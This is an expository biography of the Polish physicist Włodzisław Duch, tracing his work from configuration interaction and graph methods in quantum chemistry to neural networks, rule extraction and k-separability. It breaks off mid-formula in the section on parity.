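# Włodzisław Duch: a career from quantum chemistry to computational intelligence

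## Physics training and quantum chemistry, 1972–1987

Włodzisław Duch (born 1954) is a Polish physicist at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń who works on neural networks, artificial intelligence and the brain. He began in quantum chemistry, which computes the properties of molecules from the equations of quantum mechanics. His main problem there was how to list, number and handle the very large sets of states that even a few electrons can occupy.

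According to Duch's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he began studying physics in Toruń in 1972, earned his master's degree with highest honours in 1977 and completed his doctorate in 1980. Jacek Karwowski, a quantum chemist at the same university, supervised his thesis, *Direct Configuration Interaction Method*, which won a Ministry of Education award the following year. Duch then spent two years as a postdoctoral fellow in the chemistry department of the University of Southern California in Los Angeles. In 1983 he published a paper with G. A. Segal on how an excited state of cyclopropane, a small ring molecule, absorbs light. By then he was back in Toruń as a senior assistant, and that spring the weekly *Przekrój* ran four of his articles on computers, including one about when a machine would beat a chess grandmaster.

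In 1984 he became an assistant professor and made his first visit to the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics in Garching, near Munich, staying three months. He returned many times, first as a fellow of the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which funds foreign researchers in Germany. His CV dates the eighteen-month fellowship 1985–87 in the list of posts and 1986–87 in the list of grants. His project applied symmetric group methods to quantum chemistry. In 1987 he received his habilitation, the Polish degree above the doctorate that qualifies a scholar for a professorship, for a thesis that Springer had already published as a book.

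### Configuration interaction

An orbital is a state that a single electron can occupy in an atom or molecule. It holds at most two electrons, and those two must have opposite spins. An orbital together with a choice of spin, up or down, is a spin orbital. To describe several electrons at once, theorists multiply spin orbitals together, but a plain product will not do, because electrons are identical and the state must change sign whenever two of them trade places. For two electrons in spin orbitals *a* and *b*, the simplest expression with that property is

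$$\Phi = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,[a(1)b(2) - b(1)a(2)].$$

This is a Slater determinant. It vanishes if *a* and *b* are the same spin orbital, so no two electrons can share a spin orbital, which is the Pauli principle.

One determinant is a decent first picture of many molecules. It treats each electron as if it moved in the average field of all the others, though, and real electrons dodge one another from moment to moment. Configuration interaction (CI) puts the dodging back by mixing determinants:

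$$\Psi = \sum_m c_m \Phi_m.$$

The weights *c* are chosen to give the lowest energy, which means solving the matrix equation *Hc* = *Ec*. Each entry of the matrix *H* measures how strongly the Hamiltonian, the operator for the total energy, connects one determinant with another. Karwowski and Pestka (1998), in *Configuration Interaction Methods*, trace the idea back to 1928. They also state the theorem that makes it dependable, which is that every energy from a CI calculation lies at or above the true one, and adding determinants never raises the calculated energy.

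The best answer for a given set of orbitals therefore comes from including every determinant those orbitals allow, which is full CI. This is difficult because there are so many determinants. Even a modest problem with 10 electrons and 20 orbitals has 847,660,528, since 20 orbitals make 40 spin orbitals and that is the number of ways to choose 10 of them.

Spin helps somewhat. In light molecules the Hamiltonian has no terms that act on spin, so the total spin *S* of the electrons stays fixed, and the matrix falls apart into separate blocks, one for each value of *S*. A chemist who wants a state of spin zero (a singlet) needs only the singlet block. The Weyl–Paldus formula gives the number of independent states of spin *S* for *N* electrons in *K* orbitals:

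$$D = \frac{2S+1}{K+1}\binom{K+1}{N/2-S}\binom{K+1}{N/2+S+1}.$$

For the same 10 electrons in 20 orbitals it gives 52,581,816 singlets, about a sixteenth of the full number of determinants. A program that doesn't account for total spin would normally use only the 240,374,016 determinants with five electrons of each spin. Compared with those, which is fairer, the number of singlets is smaller by a factor of about four and a half. That reduction is useful, but the matrix still has more than fifty million rows.

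Most calculations shorten the list of configurations, typically by keeping one reference configuration and those that differ from it in the placement of one or two electrons. Karwowski and Pestka cite a theorem that applies when the number of separate electron pairs grows, as with hydrogen molecules far apart. If an expansion stops at a fixed number of moved electrons, the correlation energy it recovers per pair falls to zero. Correlation energy is the part of the energy that a single determinant misses. Duch returned to this defect in 1994, in work with Geerd Diercksen on corrections to the energy.

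### What the direct method avoids storing

A traditional CI program computes the matrix *H*, stores it and then diagonalises it. For the singlet block above, *H* has about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ entries. Nearly all are zero, but the program has to determine which. According to Karwowski and Pestka, comparing pairs of configurations takes more than 90 per cent of the time needed to build even a matrix of dimension 1,000.

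Björn Roos found the way round this in 1972. Iterative methods for such equations never look at *H* by itself. They need only its product with a trial vector, *B* = *HC*, over and over, with a better *C* each time. And the entries of *H* are far from independent of one another. Each has the form

$$H_{mn} = \sum_{ij} a^{mn}_{ij}\,(i|j) + \sum_{ijkl} b^{mn}_{ijkl}\,(ij|kl),$$

where the brackets are integrals over one or two electrons, and the coupling constants *a* and *b* are pure numbers that depend only on how the two states fill the orbitals and combine the spins. With *K* orbitals there are roughly *K*⁴/8 two-electron integrals. For 20 orbitals that makes 20,000, so the quadrillions of entries all derive from a short list.

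Direct CI works through the short list of integrals one at a time. For each integral, the program finds every pair of states with a nonzero coupling constant, multiplies the integral by that constant and by the corresponding component of *C*, and adds the result to the corresponding component of *B*. It never constructs the matrix, in memory or on tape, but it must keep both *B* and *C* in fast memory because each integral involves components scattered throughout them.

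Roos's scheme depends on computing coupling constants quickly, which was the subject of Duch's doctoral work. He extended the scheme to expansions that start from several reference configurations, using formulas for the constants derived from the theory of permutations.

### Two ways to organise spin

A rival approach was already well advanced. Josef Paldus had started in the mid-1970s from operators *E*ᵢⱼ that move an electron from orbital *j* to orbital *i* and leave its spin alone. Dobrautz, Smart and Alavi (2019), in *Efficient Formulation of Full Configuration Interaction Quantum Monte Carlo*, go through the argument. A Hamiltonian without spin terms is a combination of these operators, and they obey the rule

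$$[E_{ij},E_{kl}] = \delta_{jk}E_{il} - \delta_{il}E_{kj},$$

which is the algebra of the unitary group, the group of transformations that mix the orbitals among themselves. Mathematicians had labelled the states on which this group acts a generation earlier. Paldus took over their labels and boiled each one down to a small table of whole numbers.

Isaiah Shavitt then represented the tables as a graph. *Efficient classical representation and quantum state preparation of complete active space wavefunctions* (2026) describes a walk through this graph as beginning at a single starting node and taking one step per orbital. Each step leaves the orbital empty, adds one electron and raises the total spin by a half, adds one electron and lowers the total spin by a half, or adds two electrons. The number of electrons and the total spin determine the node where the walk must end, and every complete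 walk represents one spin-adapted state.

The graph is far more compact than a list of its walks. *Spin-adapted state preparation for quantum chemistry* (2026) gives the number of nodes for singlets with *d* electrons in *d* orbitals as (*d*+2)(*d*+3)(*d*+4)/24 when *d* is even. For *d* = 20, the graph has 506 nodes and 5,924,217,936 walks.

Karwowski and Duch kept spin and orbitals separate for longer. The symmetric group approach, named after the group of all permutations of *N* objects, uses two lists. One holds the orbital configurations, which record only whether each orbital has zero, one or two electrons. The other holds the ways the spins of the unpaired electrons can combine. Four unpaired electrons can form a singlet in 2 ways and a triplet (a state of spin one) in 3, while twenty can form a singlet in 16,796 ways.

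The program combines the two lists only when it needs a matrix element. It finds the permutation that best matches the orbitals of one configuration to those of the other, then looks up how that permutation acts on the spin functions. This gives a block of coupling constants covering every combination of spin functions for that pair of configurations, whereas Shavitt's graph gives the constants one at a time. The same few permutations recur, so the program can reuse its results.

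Accounts of the approach's long history differ. Karwowski and Pestka list the Japanese physicist Masao Kotani, then Harris, Ruedenberg, Gerratt and Karwowski. The historical appendix of *The Quantum Paldus Transform* (2025) traces it from Yamanouchi and Kotani through Salmon and Sarma to Duch and Karwowski, and credits the last two with formalising it.

Karwowski and Pestka write that algorithms built on the method are "simpler and more efficient" than those from the unitary group approach, and that its graphs are more compact. Karwowski is one of the method's inventors, and for this claim he cites a 1987 paper that he and Duch wrote about their own program. The method does have a structural advantage, since it gives a block of numbers where the unitary group approach gives a single number. But the review does not compare the speed of programs using the two approaches on the same molecule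 and machine. Dobrautz and colleagues, who chose the unitary group for their own work, simply call the two approaches closely related.

### The book on graphs

Duch wrote *GRMS or Graphical Representation of Model Spaces* while he held posts in Garching and Toruń, and Springer's page for the book (1986) dates it to November 1986. A model space is the finite set of many-electron states within which researchers search for a solution. In his *Preface* (1986), Duch notes the popularity of Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists use to track particle interactions, and finds it odd that nobody had drawn the space of states itself. The book's question is "how to visualize the space of all many-particle states".

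*GRMS or Graphical Representation of Model Spaces* (1986) has two parts. The first, "Architecture of Model Spaces", builds the graphs and adapts them in turn to spin, orbital angular momentum and the spatial symmetry of the molecule. The second, on matrix elements, is called "Matrix Elements and Graphs" in the publisher's contents list and "Quantum Mechanics in Finite Dimensional Spaces" in the more detailed list in the Japanese library catalogue CiNii.

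One idea carries both parts. Draw a level for each orbital, and let an arc between levels stand for what happens at that orbital. A path from top to bottom is then one complete assignment of electrons, in other words one basis state. What a path means exactly depends on how many kinds of arc, or slopes, the graph allows:

- In a two-slope graph the levels are spin orbitals, each either empty or full. A path has 2*K* arcs and is one Slater determinant.
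- In a three-slope graph the levels are orbitals with zero, one or two electrons. A path has *K* arcs and is one orbital configuration, with the spins left open.
- In a four-slope graph the single-electron arc splits in two, for spin going up and spin going down. A path is one spin-adapted state, and the graph is Shavitt's.

The symmetric group approach uses a three-slope graph for the orbitals and a small two-slope graph for the spins. In the spin graph, which quantum chemists had long known as the branching diagram, each unpaired electron raises or lowers the total spin by one half.

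In *Ŝ2—adapted graphs* (1986), Duch notes that whole monographs already covered the construction of spin states, and that for his purpose he mainly needed "proper graphical labels" for them. Good labels are enough because he reads the matrix elements off the graph in the second part of the book. In *Matrix elements in the Ŝ2—adapted space* (1986), he maintains that his graphs give the same results as group theory with much simpler concepts. A reader can test this claim on a small case.

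### Two electrons in three orbitals

In the three-slope graph for 2 electrons in 3 orbitals, each vertex represents the number of electrons placed in the orbitals considered so far, and its weight is the number of paths that reach it from the start.

After the first orbital, the electron count can be 0, 1 or 2. One path leads to each count, so each has a weight of 1.

After the second orbital, one path leads to 0 electrons (both orbitals empty), two lead to 1 electron, and three lead to 2 electrons (both in the first orbital, one in each, or both in the second). The weights are these path counts, 1, 2 and 3.

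The third orbital must bring the total to 2 electrons, so it takes two after the vertex with 0, one after the vertex with 1, or none after the vertex with 2. The final weight is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, so there are 6 orbital configurations.

Each arc also has a weight, which is used to number the paths. The arcs arriving at a vertex are ordered by how many electrons they place in the orbital: none, then one, then two. An arc's weight is the sum of the weights of the vertices where the earlier arcs in that order start. At the final vertex, the "empty" arc has weight 0, the "single" arc has weight 3 because three paths arrive by the "empty" arc, and the "pair" arc has weight 3 + 2 = 5. A path's number is the sum of its arc weights plus 1.

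| Electrons in orbitals 1, 2, 3 | Arc weights | Number | Spin states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 | 1 singlet |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 | 2 | 1 singlet, 1 triplet |
| 0, 2, 0 | 0 + 2 + 0 | 3 | 1 singlet |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 + 0 + 3 | 4 | 1 singlet, 1 triplet |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 + 1 + 3 | 5 | 1 singlet, 1 triplet |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 + 0 + 5 | 6 | 1 singlet |

The numbers run from 1 to 6 without gaps or repeats, and a program can compute any of them with a few additions instead of searching a list. It can also work out the orbital occupations from a number. For number 5, it subtracts 1 to get 4. The largest arc weight at the final vertex that does not exceed 4 is 3, so orbital 3 holds one electron, leaving 1. At the preceding vertex, the "single" arc has weight 1, so orbital 2 holds the other electron and orbital 1 is empty.

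Two electrons in one orbital must have opposite spins, which allows only a singlet. Two electrons in different orbitals can form a singlet or a triplet. That makes 6 singlets and 3 triplets, as the Weyl–Paldus formula also gives. Each triplet consists of three states with different spin orientations, so the total is 6 + 3 × 3 = 15 states. The two-slope graph also gives 15, the number of ways to choose 2 of 6 spin orbitals.

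Adding a fourth orbital would extend the graph without changing the existing path numbers, because paths that leave the new orbital empty get a weight of 0 there. In *Labeling and ordering the paths* (1986), Duch generalizes this: smaller model spaces are subgraphs of larger ones, which gives the paths a natural order.

The program also uses the graph to find the pairs of configurations that each integral connects, a search that direct CI requires. For example, an integral that moves one electron from orbital 1 to orbital 2 connects configuration 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5. In each pair, the two paths separate at the start and rejoin after orbital 2, forming a loop. The permutation depends only on this loop, not on the path the two configurations share afterwards. In a large graph, one loop may have thousands of shared continuations, so the program works out the loop once and applies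 the result to all of them. It never has to examine pairs that the integral does not connect.

*Physical intuitions and graphs* (1986) takes water, a benchmark of the time, as an example of realistic size, with 10 electrons in 14 orbitals. The space has 270,270 orbital configurations and 1,002,001 singlets, of which 256,473 have the full symmetry of the molecule. Its three-slope graph needs 105 vertices. Duch printed such graphs on an ordinary line printer, one to a page. Solving the full problem had taken other researchers four hours on a Cray-1S supercomputer, and the graph did not make that calculation quick. Duch wanted it for comparing approximations, since a truncated space has the same graph with some paths missing.

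He also meant the book for nuclear physicists. Protons and neutrons have a property called isospin that follows the same mathematics as electron spin, and *(Ĵ2,T̂2)—adapted graphs* (1986) applies the method to the nuclear shell model. Duch notes that programs in that field often used plain determinants because matrix elements between them are simpler, although this required much larger spaces.

### What became of it

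The habilitation thesis behind the book won a Ministry of Education award, as Duch's doctorate had. Karwowski and Pestka recommend the book for its detailed analysis of model spaces and the ways of drawing them, though Karwowski is Duch's former supervisor. Authors less closely connected to Duch tend to cite the papers he wrote with Karwowski. Dobrautz and colleagues cite their 1982 paper, and *The Quantum Paldus Transform* credits the pair for the symmetric group approach as a whole. Other researchers kept looking for better graphical representations. In *Alternative graphical representation of determinantal many‐electron states* (2006), Sten Rettrup, who knew the Toruń work first-hand and had published with Duch and Karwowski in 1988, proposed a numbering scheme for determinants that relies on vertex weights and uses the arcs only for illustration.

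The subtitle of *GRMS, or, Graphical representation of model spaces* (1986), "Vol. 1 Basics", suggests that Duch planned more than one volume. The catalogue entries in CiNii and at Texas A&M University list only volume 1, but both leave the closing date open, as libraries do for a set still in progress. None of Duch's later books is about quantum chemistry, so the second volume almost certainly never appeared. The closest thing to a sequel may be a primer of about 90 pages on matrix elements, with exercises, that he issued as a technical report in Toruń in 1994.

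Graphical methods of this family are still in use, mostly in Shavitt's version. Dobrautz and colleagues name three established program packages, Columbus, Molcas and GAMESS, that use it to handle spin. They combined Shavitt's graph with a method that randomly samples the full CI space, and computed the energy gap between two spin states of the cobalt atom. In January 2026, *cuGUGA* adapted the approach to graphics processors. The newest users are in quantum computing. *Spin-adapted state preparation for quantum chemistry* and two other recent papers use the mathematics of Paldus and Shavitt to load molecular states of definite spin into a quantum computer. Fewer researchers have adopted the separate orbital and spin graphs that Duch and Karwowski preferred.

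## The move to neural networks in Toruń, 1988–2002

Duch kept working on quantum chemistry after he took up neural networks. He worked on both through the first half of the 1990s, and as late as 1999 he published a paper with Jarosław Meller on the symmetric group approach. His CV lists grants in both fields from 1991 to 1993. The State Committee for Scientific Research (KBN), then Poland's main research funder, paid for his work on configuration interaction, while his university gave him small grants for "Models of neural networks" and "What can you teach neural networks?"

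The change is easier to see in his visits abroad:

| Years | Host | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Chemistry, University of Southern California | 6 weeks |
| 1988–94 | Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, Garching | 6 weeks to 3 months a year |
| 1990 | Quantum Theory Project, University of Florida | 6 weeks |
| 1991, 1992 | Chemistry, University of Alberta | 5 weeks, then 1 month |
| 1994 | Chemistry, Rikkyo University, Tokyo | 3 months |
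| 1995 | Center for Neural Networks, King's College London, and a technical institute in Reims | not stated |
| 1996 | Computer science, Kyushu Institute of Technology | 3 months |
| 1996–2001 | Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, Garching | 1–2 months a year |
| 1997 | Max Planck Institute for Psychological Research, Munich | 1 month |
| 1997 | Artificial intelligence, Louis Pasteur University, Strasbourg | 1 month |
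| 2000 | Computer science, Meiji University, Kawasaki | 1 month |

Geerd Diercksen, Duch's collaborator in Garching, co-authored both Duch's main chemistry paper of 1994 and his main neural network paper of 1995.

Duch gives no reason for the change of field in his CV or in his main papers of the period. The closest he comes is in Duch, Jankowski and colleagues (1995), who write that their "original motivation" for one program came from cognitive modelling, the attempt to build computer models of how people recognise, classify and reason. He was already interested in such questions in 1983, when he wrote in *Przekrój* about whether computers think.

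### An error that grows with the molecule

The 1994 chemistry paper dealt with the defect of shortened CI expansions, which lose accuracy as a system grows. A simple model shows why. Take *N* hydrogen molecules, too far apart to affect one another, and allow each only one alternative to its starting configuration, with both electrons in a higher orbital. Call the energy of that alternative 2Δ and the strength of its coupling to the starting configuration *K*. For one molecule, CI gives the exact correlation energy of the model, Δ − √(Δ² + *K*²). For *N* molecules the right answer is *N* times as much. But an expansion that moves at most two electrons can never have two molecules in the alternative state at once, and it gives

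$$E_N = \Delta - \sqrt{\Delta^2 + N K^2}.$$

For large *N* this grows only as the square root of *N*. If *K* is a quarter of Δ, the calculation recovers 89 per cent of the correlation energy for ten molecules and 55 per cent for a hundred. The method is therefore not size-extensive. This matters when comparing a large molecule with its fragments, because the error is larger for the whole than for the parts and so does not cancel.

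The usual remedy is to correct the energy afterwards. Ernest Davidson's 1974 formula multiplies the calculated correlation energy by 1 − *c*₀², where *c*₀ is the weight of the starting determinant, and adds the result. In the model it raises the 89 per cent to 99, but the 55 per cent only to 72, which leaves room for better formulas. Simons (1989), in *Size Extensivity Correction for Complete Active Space Multiconfiguration Self-Consistent-Field Configuration Interaction Energies*, derived a correction that helped justify formulas other chemists had found useful in practice. Duch and Diercksen (1994), in *Size-extensivity corrections in configuration interaction methods*, identified the sources of the errors and proposed new corrections for expansions that start from one configuration and for those that start from several.

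The *Literature* page of PyBEST, a quantum chemistry package from Toruń, still lists the paper along with Davidson's, among references that run to 2026. A citation from Duch's own university is modest evidence of influence, but this one comes from working software more than thirty years after the paper.

### Building a department

In 1988 Duch became an associate professor (docent) and his university's vice-president for computing, a post he held until 1991. He planned and set up six computer laboratories under one national programme and supervised about ten people writing physics simulations under another. In 1990 he took over the Department of Computer Methods. Since 2000 he has headed it as the Department of Informatics, with the rank of full professor.

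The largest grant in Duch's CV for these years was for teaching. TEMPUS, a European Community programme for universities in central and eastern Europe, gave 785,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over three years from 1992 to the project "Computer Based Education". Duch coordinated it from Toruń, with partners in Cambridge, Leeds, Toulouse, Reims, Garching and Munich. His research grants were smaller. The KBN grant for "Neurofuzzy systems" in 1995–97 was worth 133,000 złoty. Another grant in 1995, of about $25,000, paid for a local network in the building the department shared with the physicists.

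In 1997 he received the title of professor "of theoretical physics and informatics". By then he had a group around him, including Norbert Jankowski, Rafał Adamczak and Karol Grudziński, who won KBN grants for their doctoral work between 1998 and 2001. Duch was a founding member of the Polish Neural Network Society and has sat on its board since 1995. The society's profile of him, *Włodzisław Duch*, gives the same dates, but it reproduces an older copy of his CV and so does not confirm them independently.

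### What a neural network does

A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by links of adjustable strength, called weights. Duch and Diercksen (1995), in *Feature Space Mapping as a Universal Adaptive System*, describe the type that most people used at the time, the multilayer perceptron. Its units stand in layers, and signals pass in one direction from the input layer to the output layer. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and puts the total *x* through an S-shaped function:

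$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x/T}}.$$

The output is close to 0 for low totals and close to 1 for high ones, and *T* sets how sharply it rises in between.

Training starts from random weights. The program runs through examples with known answers *Y*, compares them with the network's outputs *F*, and computes the error

$$E(W) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum (Y - F_W(X))^2.$$

A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the output layer to find how the error depends on each weight, and the program changes all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training may take tens of thousands of passes through the examples. If it succeeds, the network also gives good answers for cases that were not in the training examples.

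Duch and Diercksen were sceptical of the fashion for neural networks. The number of papers under "neural networks" in *Physics Abstracts* had roughly doubled between 1991 and 1992, and they complained that people now called almost every parallel algorithm "neural". In an earlier article they had concluded that, for most problems in physics and chemistry, fitting a formula directly should be more accurate than training a network.

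They also had a technical objection to S-shaped functions, which do not fall back to zero after rising. A single unit therefore divides the whole input space in two along a flat boundary that extends to infinity, and a network of such units assigns a class to every input, however little it resembles the training examples. Because training starts from random weights, the designer also has little control over where the boundaries end up.

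### Feature Space Mapping

Their alternative was a network whose units respond only within a limited region. The output of a unit in Feature Space Mapping (FSM) is a product of one-dimensional functions, one for each feature of the data. In the simplest version these are bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves:

$$g(X) = \prod_i e^{-(X_i - D_i)^2/\sigma_i^2}.$$

The numbers *D* set the centre of the region, and the numbers σ set its width along each feature. The idea came from quantum chemistry, where floating Gaussian functions, which can be centred at any point in space, are used to build orbitals. Duch had already used products of this kind, centred on the data points, in *Floating Gaussian Mapping* (1994).

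Suppose a unit has its centre at a temperature of 39 °C and a pulse of 100, with widths of 1 degree and 20 beats. A patient with 39.5 °C and a pulse of 110 gives an output of *e*^(−0.25) × *e*^(−0.25), or about 0.61. A patient with 37 °C and a pulse of 100 gives *e*^(−4) × 1, or about 0.02, because one factor close to zero makes the whole product small. If the unit added the two curves instead, the second patient would score about half the maximum.

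Multiplication thus serves as a logical "and", and the unit amounts to the rule "if the temperature is about 39 and the pulse is about 100, then the patient belongs to this class". Such a rule is fuzzy because its condition can hold to any degree between 0 and 1, which is why Duch and Diercksen call their network a neurofuzzy system.

FSM learns mainly by adding units. When a new example arrives, the program measures the network's error and the distance to the nearest unit. If both exceed set limits, it creates a unit centred on the example, with a weight equal to the error. Otherwise it adjusts the existing units. The number of rules therefore depends on how varied the data are.

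The product form also helps when some values are missing. If only the temperature is known, the program drops the factors for everything else and keeps the units that still respond. It then looks for values of an unknown feature, such as pulse, that keep the response above a small threshold, fixes one, and moves on to the next unknown feature, backing up at dead ends. By searching one dimension at a time, it finds every stored fact that fits what is known. FSM can fill in any missing part of a pattern, unlike an ordinary perceptron, which runs only from input to output. Duch and Diercksen applied FSM to recognising molecular spectra and to working out how simple electrical circuits behave.

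Few of the individual parts were new. Duch and Diercksen acknowledge that FSM with Gaussian curves is a special case of radial basis function networks, that John Platt had already built one that grew as it learned, and that other researchers had shown these networks to be equivalent to fuzzy expert systems. Duch and Diercksen went further in allowing other shapes, such as a pair of S-curves that forms a flat-topped window, and in their method of retrieval.

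The approach can also require many units. If the data form clusters on a *k* × *k* grid, FSM needs a unit for each of the *k*² clusters, while a network that adds one-dimensional curves needs only about 4*k* units. For *k* = 100, that is 10,000 units compared with 400.

### A physicist's account of the mind

In *Computational physics of the mind* (1996), Duch used the same mathematics for a much more ambitious purpose, a model of the mind. The paper grew out of a summer school for physicists, whose organisers he thanks for letting him lecture on "such a strange subject". He observes that a brain has far too many variables to follow in detail, but that its activity tends to settle into stable patterns, which physicists call attractors. He takes these patterns to be perceptions and thoughts. This lets him replace the activity of the neurons with a much smaller "mind space", whose axes are features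 such as colour or shape. Each attractor becomes a fuzzy region in that space, like the region of an FSM unit, and the state of the mind is a point that noise moves around until it climbs to the centre of a region. For a rat that has learned to expect food with a green light and a shock with a red one, Duch draws one region where green meets pleasure and another where red meets fear. He treats mind and brain as two descriptions of one thing and concludes that the mind–body problem does not arise.

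His mathematical demonstration uses a very small system, with three variables and four stable states, which four Gaussian functions approximate well. It supports the claim that simple regions can stand in for complicated dynamics, at least in easy cases. The philosophical conclusion needs further support. Duch assumes from the start that a stable pattern of activity is an experience, and the geometry does not explain why any experience should accompany the pattern. He writes that the qualitative character of the rat's experience is "quite obvious", which is the point a philosopher would dispute.

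### Rules for mushrooms

A trained perceptron may classify well and still be useless as an explanation, because what it has learned is spread over a large number of weights. Rule extraction turns that knowledge into statements a person can read. Duch, Adamczak and Krzysztof Grąbczewski published a method for it in 1996, based on constraining the network while it trains. They add to the error a penalty proportional to

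$$W^2(W-1)^2(W+1)^2$$

for each weight *W*. The penalty vanishes only when the weight is 0, 1 or −1, so training pushes the weights towards those three values. As the S-curves also become steeper, each unit turns into a yes-or-no test.

For instance, a unit can have one input for every possible odour, with a weight of −1 for almond, anise and "none" and 0 for the rest. Its total is −1 for a mushroom with one of those three odours and 0 for any other. With a threshold of −0.5, the unit switches on exactly when the odour is *not* almond, anise or "none".

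That test turned out to be remarkably effective on a standard collection of data. The *Mushroom Database* (1987), which Jeff Schlimmer contributed to a public archive, describes 8,124 mushrooms by 22 attributes, such as odour, cap colour and habitat. It classes 4,208 of them as edible and 3,916 as poisonous. Schlimmer's own learning program had levelled off at 95 per cent correct. In February 1997 Duch sent the archive a set of rules, with a letter saying that in the past year alone he had seen about ten papers that arrived at "quite complex rules" for the same data. His were short. A mushroom counts as poisonous if it meets any of these conditions:

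| Condition | Poisonous mushrooms still missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|
| The odour is not almond, anise or none | 120 | 98.52% |
| The spore print is green | 48 | 99.41% |
| There is no odour, the stalk is scaly below the ring, and it is not brown above the ring | 8 | 99.90% |
| It grows among leaves and has a white cap | 0 | 100% |

Odour alone identifies 3,796 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms without misclassifying any edible ones. A green spore print identifies another 72, the third condition 40 more, and the last condition the remaining 8. The Toruń lecture page *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks* gives the same counts for the first two conditions.

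Rules like these have clear advantages over a table of weights. A mushroom expert can check each one against what is known about the species. The rules use only 6 of the 22 attributes, so nobody has to record the other 16, including the shape of the stalk root, which is missing for 2,480 mushrooms. A reader can also see what kind of mistake would result from dropping the other three conditions and keeping only the odour rule. That rule is 98.52 per cent accurate, but 120 of the 4,328 mushrooms it passes as edible are poisonous, or about one in 36.

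Even the full set of rules is not a reliable way to identify edible mushrooms in the wild. The records are hypothetical samples of 23 species drawn from a field guide, and according to that guide, no simple rule can tell whether a mushroom is edible. The "poisonous" class also includes species of unknown edibility. The percentages cover the whole collection, with no mushrooms held back for testing, so they measure how well the rules summarise these records, not how well they would classify new ones.

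Other data have no short summary of this kind, even when a network can classify them easily. Suppose a disease is present whenever a patient has at least 10 of 20 symptoms. One unit with equal weights and a threshold can decide this by counting. Rules of the form "if this symptom and that symptom" would need a separate rule for every possible set of ten symptoms, or 184,756 rules, which is too many to be readable. In 2001 Duch and Grudziński proposed another kind of rule, which classifies a case by its similarity to a typical example. Such a rule can be easier to follow when many features each contribute a little, though the reader has to accept the program's measure of similarity.

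### DuchSoft and GhostMiner

Duch also tried to commercialize the work. For ten years from 1998 he was president of DuchSoft, a research and development company. It created GhostMiner, a program for data mining (searching large collections of records for useful patterns) that included FSM among its methods. Fujitsu took over GhostMiner and marketed it. In March 2001 Duch also became president of a second company, Kopernik.pl, which lasted only until the end of 2002.

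## Singapore and the European Neural Network Society, 2003–2011

According to his CV, Duch took a sabbatical year in 2003 as a senior fellow at the School of Computer Engineering of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The CV then lists him as a visiting professor there for six months of every year from 2004 to 2007, and as Nanyang Visiting Professor for four months a year from 2010 to 2012. The Polish Academy of Sciences' *Prof. dr hab. Włodzisław Duch*, a short biography from 2026, lists him as visiting professor continuously from 2003 to 2009, and a festival biography, *Włodzisław Duch*, gives a single span, 2003–2012. The CV is the most detailed of the three, and the shorter accounts may have left out a gap. His papers of 2006 and 2007 have a Nanyang address beside the Toruń one, which fits either version but doesn't show whether he held a post there in 2008 and 2009. By the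 CV's figures, he spent about four of the ten years from 2003 to 2012 in Singapore, while remaining head of his department in Toruń.

Between 2002 and 2009 he also made ten visits, of two to four weeks each, to the Cincinnati Children's Research Foundation in the United States. His host was the department of biomedical informatics (the use of computers to analyse medical and biological data). A 2007 review of artificial intelligence in drug design is the most likely product of these visits, though Duch's list of papers does not connect it with Cincinnati. He wrote it with K. Swaminathan and J. Meller, his co-author on the 1999 symmetric group paper.

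### The society and its conference

The European Neural Network Society (ENNS) is an association of scientists, engineers and students who model the brain and behaviour, develop neural algorithms and apply them to practical problems. Its main activity is the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks (ICANN), which ENNS says has been held annually since 1991. The conference has in fact been held nearly every year, but dblp's *International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks and Machine Learning (ICANN)* lists none between the 24th in 2014 and the 25th in 2016. Members elect the president and the executive committee at a general assembly during the conference.

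Duch joined the European Neural Network Society (ENNS) in 1993. He sat on its executive committee from 2001 to 2004, was president-elect in 2005 and served two terms as president, 2006–08 and 2009–11. The society's own pages confirm both terms. According to ENNS, the elections for the 2005–07 committee took place at the 2004 conference in Budapest, and the next ones at the 17th ICANN in 2007. ENNS lists his successor, Alessandro Villa, as starting in 2011, which overlaps with the last year of Duch's second term.

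ICANN took place in Warsaw in September 2005, while Duch was president-elect. He was the first-named of four editors of the proceedings, which fill more than 1,700 pages in two volumes, one on biological inspirations and the other on formal models and applications. Erkki Oja, then the society's president, was one of his co-editors.

Little is on record about the presidency. According to his publication list, Duch co-edited the proceedings of four of the six conferences held during his two terms, those of 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2011. The student award winners listed on ENNS's *Statutes and Committees* page start in 2007. The awards may have begun under him, or the website may omit earlier winners.

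### Parity on a line

A single unit can detect whether a patient has at least 10 of 20 symptoms, but determining whether the number of symptoms is odd or even, known as the parity problem, is much harder for a neural network. The answer can be worked out from a count of the symptoms, but not with only one threshold. Duch (2006) proposed in *K-separability* to keep the count and allow more thresholds. The paper appeared in the proceedings of ICANN 2006 in Athens, one of the volumes he co-edited.

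Take strings of three bits, and give each bit a weight of 1. The eight strings then land on four points of a line:

| Sum of the bits | Strings | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | even |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | odd |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | even |
| 3 | 111 | odd |

The classes alternate, so a single cut anywhere on the line leaves both classes on at least one side. Three cuts, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, make four intervals with one class in each. For *n* bits, the sum runs from 0 to *n*, so there are *n* + 1 intervals.

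No choice of weights makes the single cut work, even for two bits. Suppose a unit switches on when the sum of its two bits, weighted by *w*₁ and *w*₂, exceeds a threshold *t*, and it should do so only when exactly one bit is 1. It must stay off for 00, so *t* cannot be negative. It must switch on for 10 and 01, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must both be greater than *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *t*, so the unit wrongly switches on for 11. The same contradiction arises for longer strings when the remaining bits are 0.

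Duch's definition generalises the picture. A set of data **X**ᵢ with two classes is k-separable if there is a direction **W** for which the projections

$$y_i = \mathbf{W}\cdot\mathbf{X}_i$$

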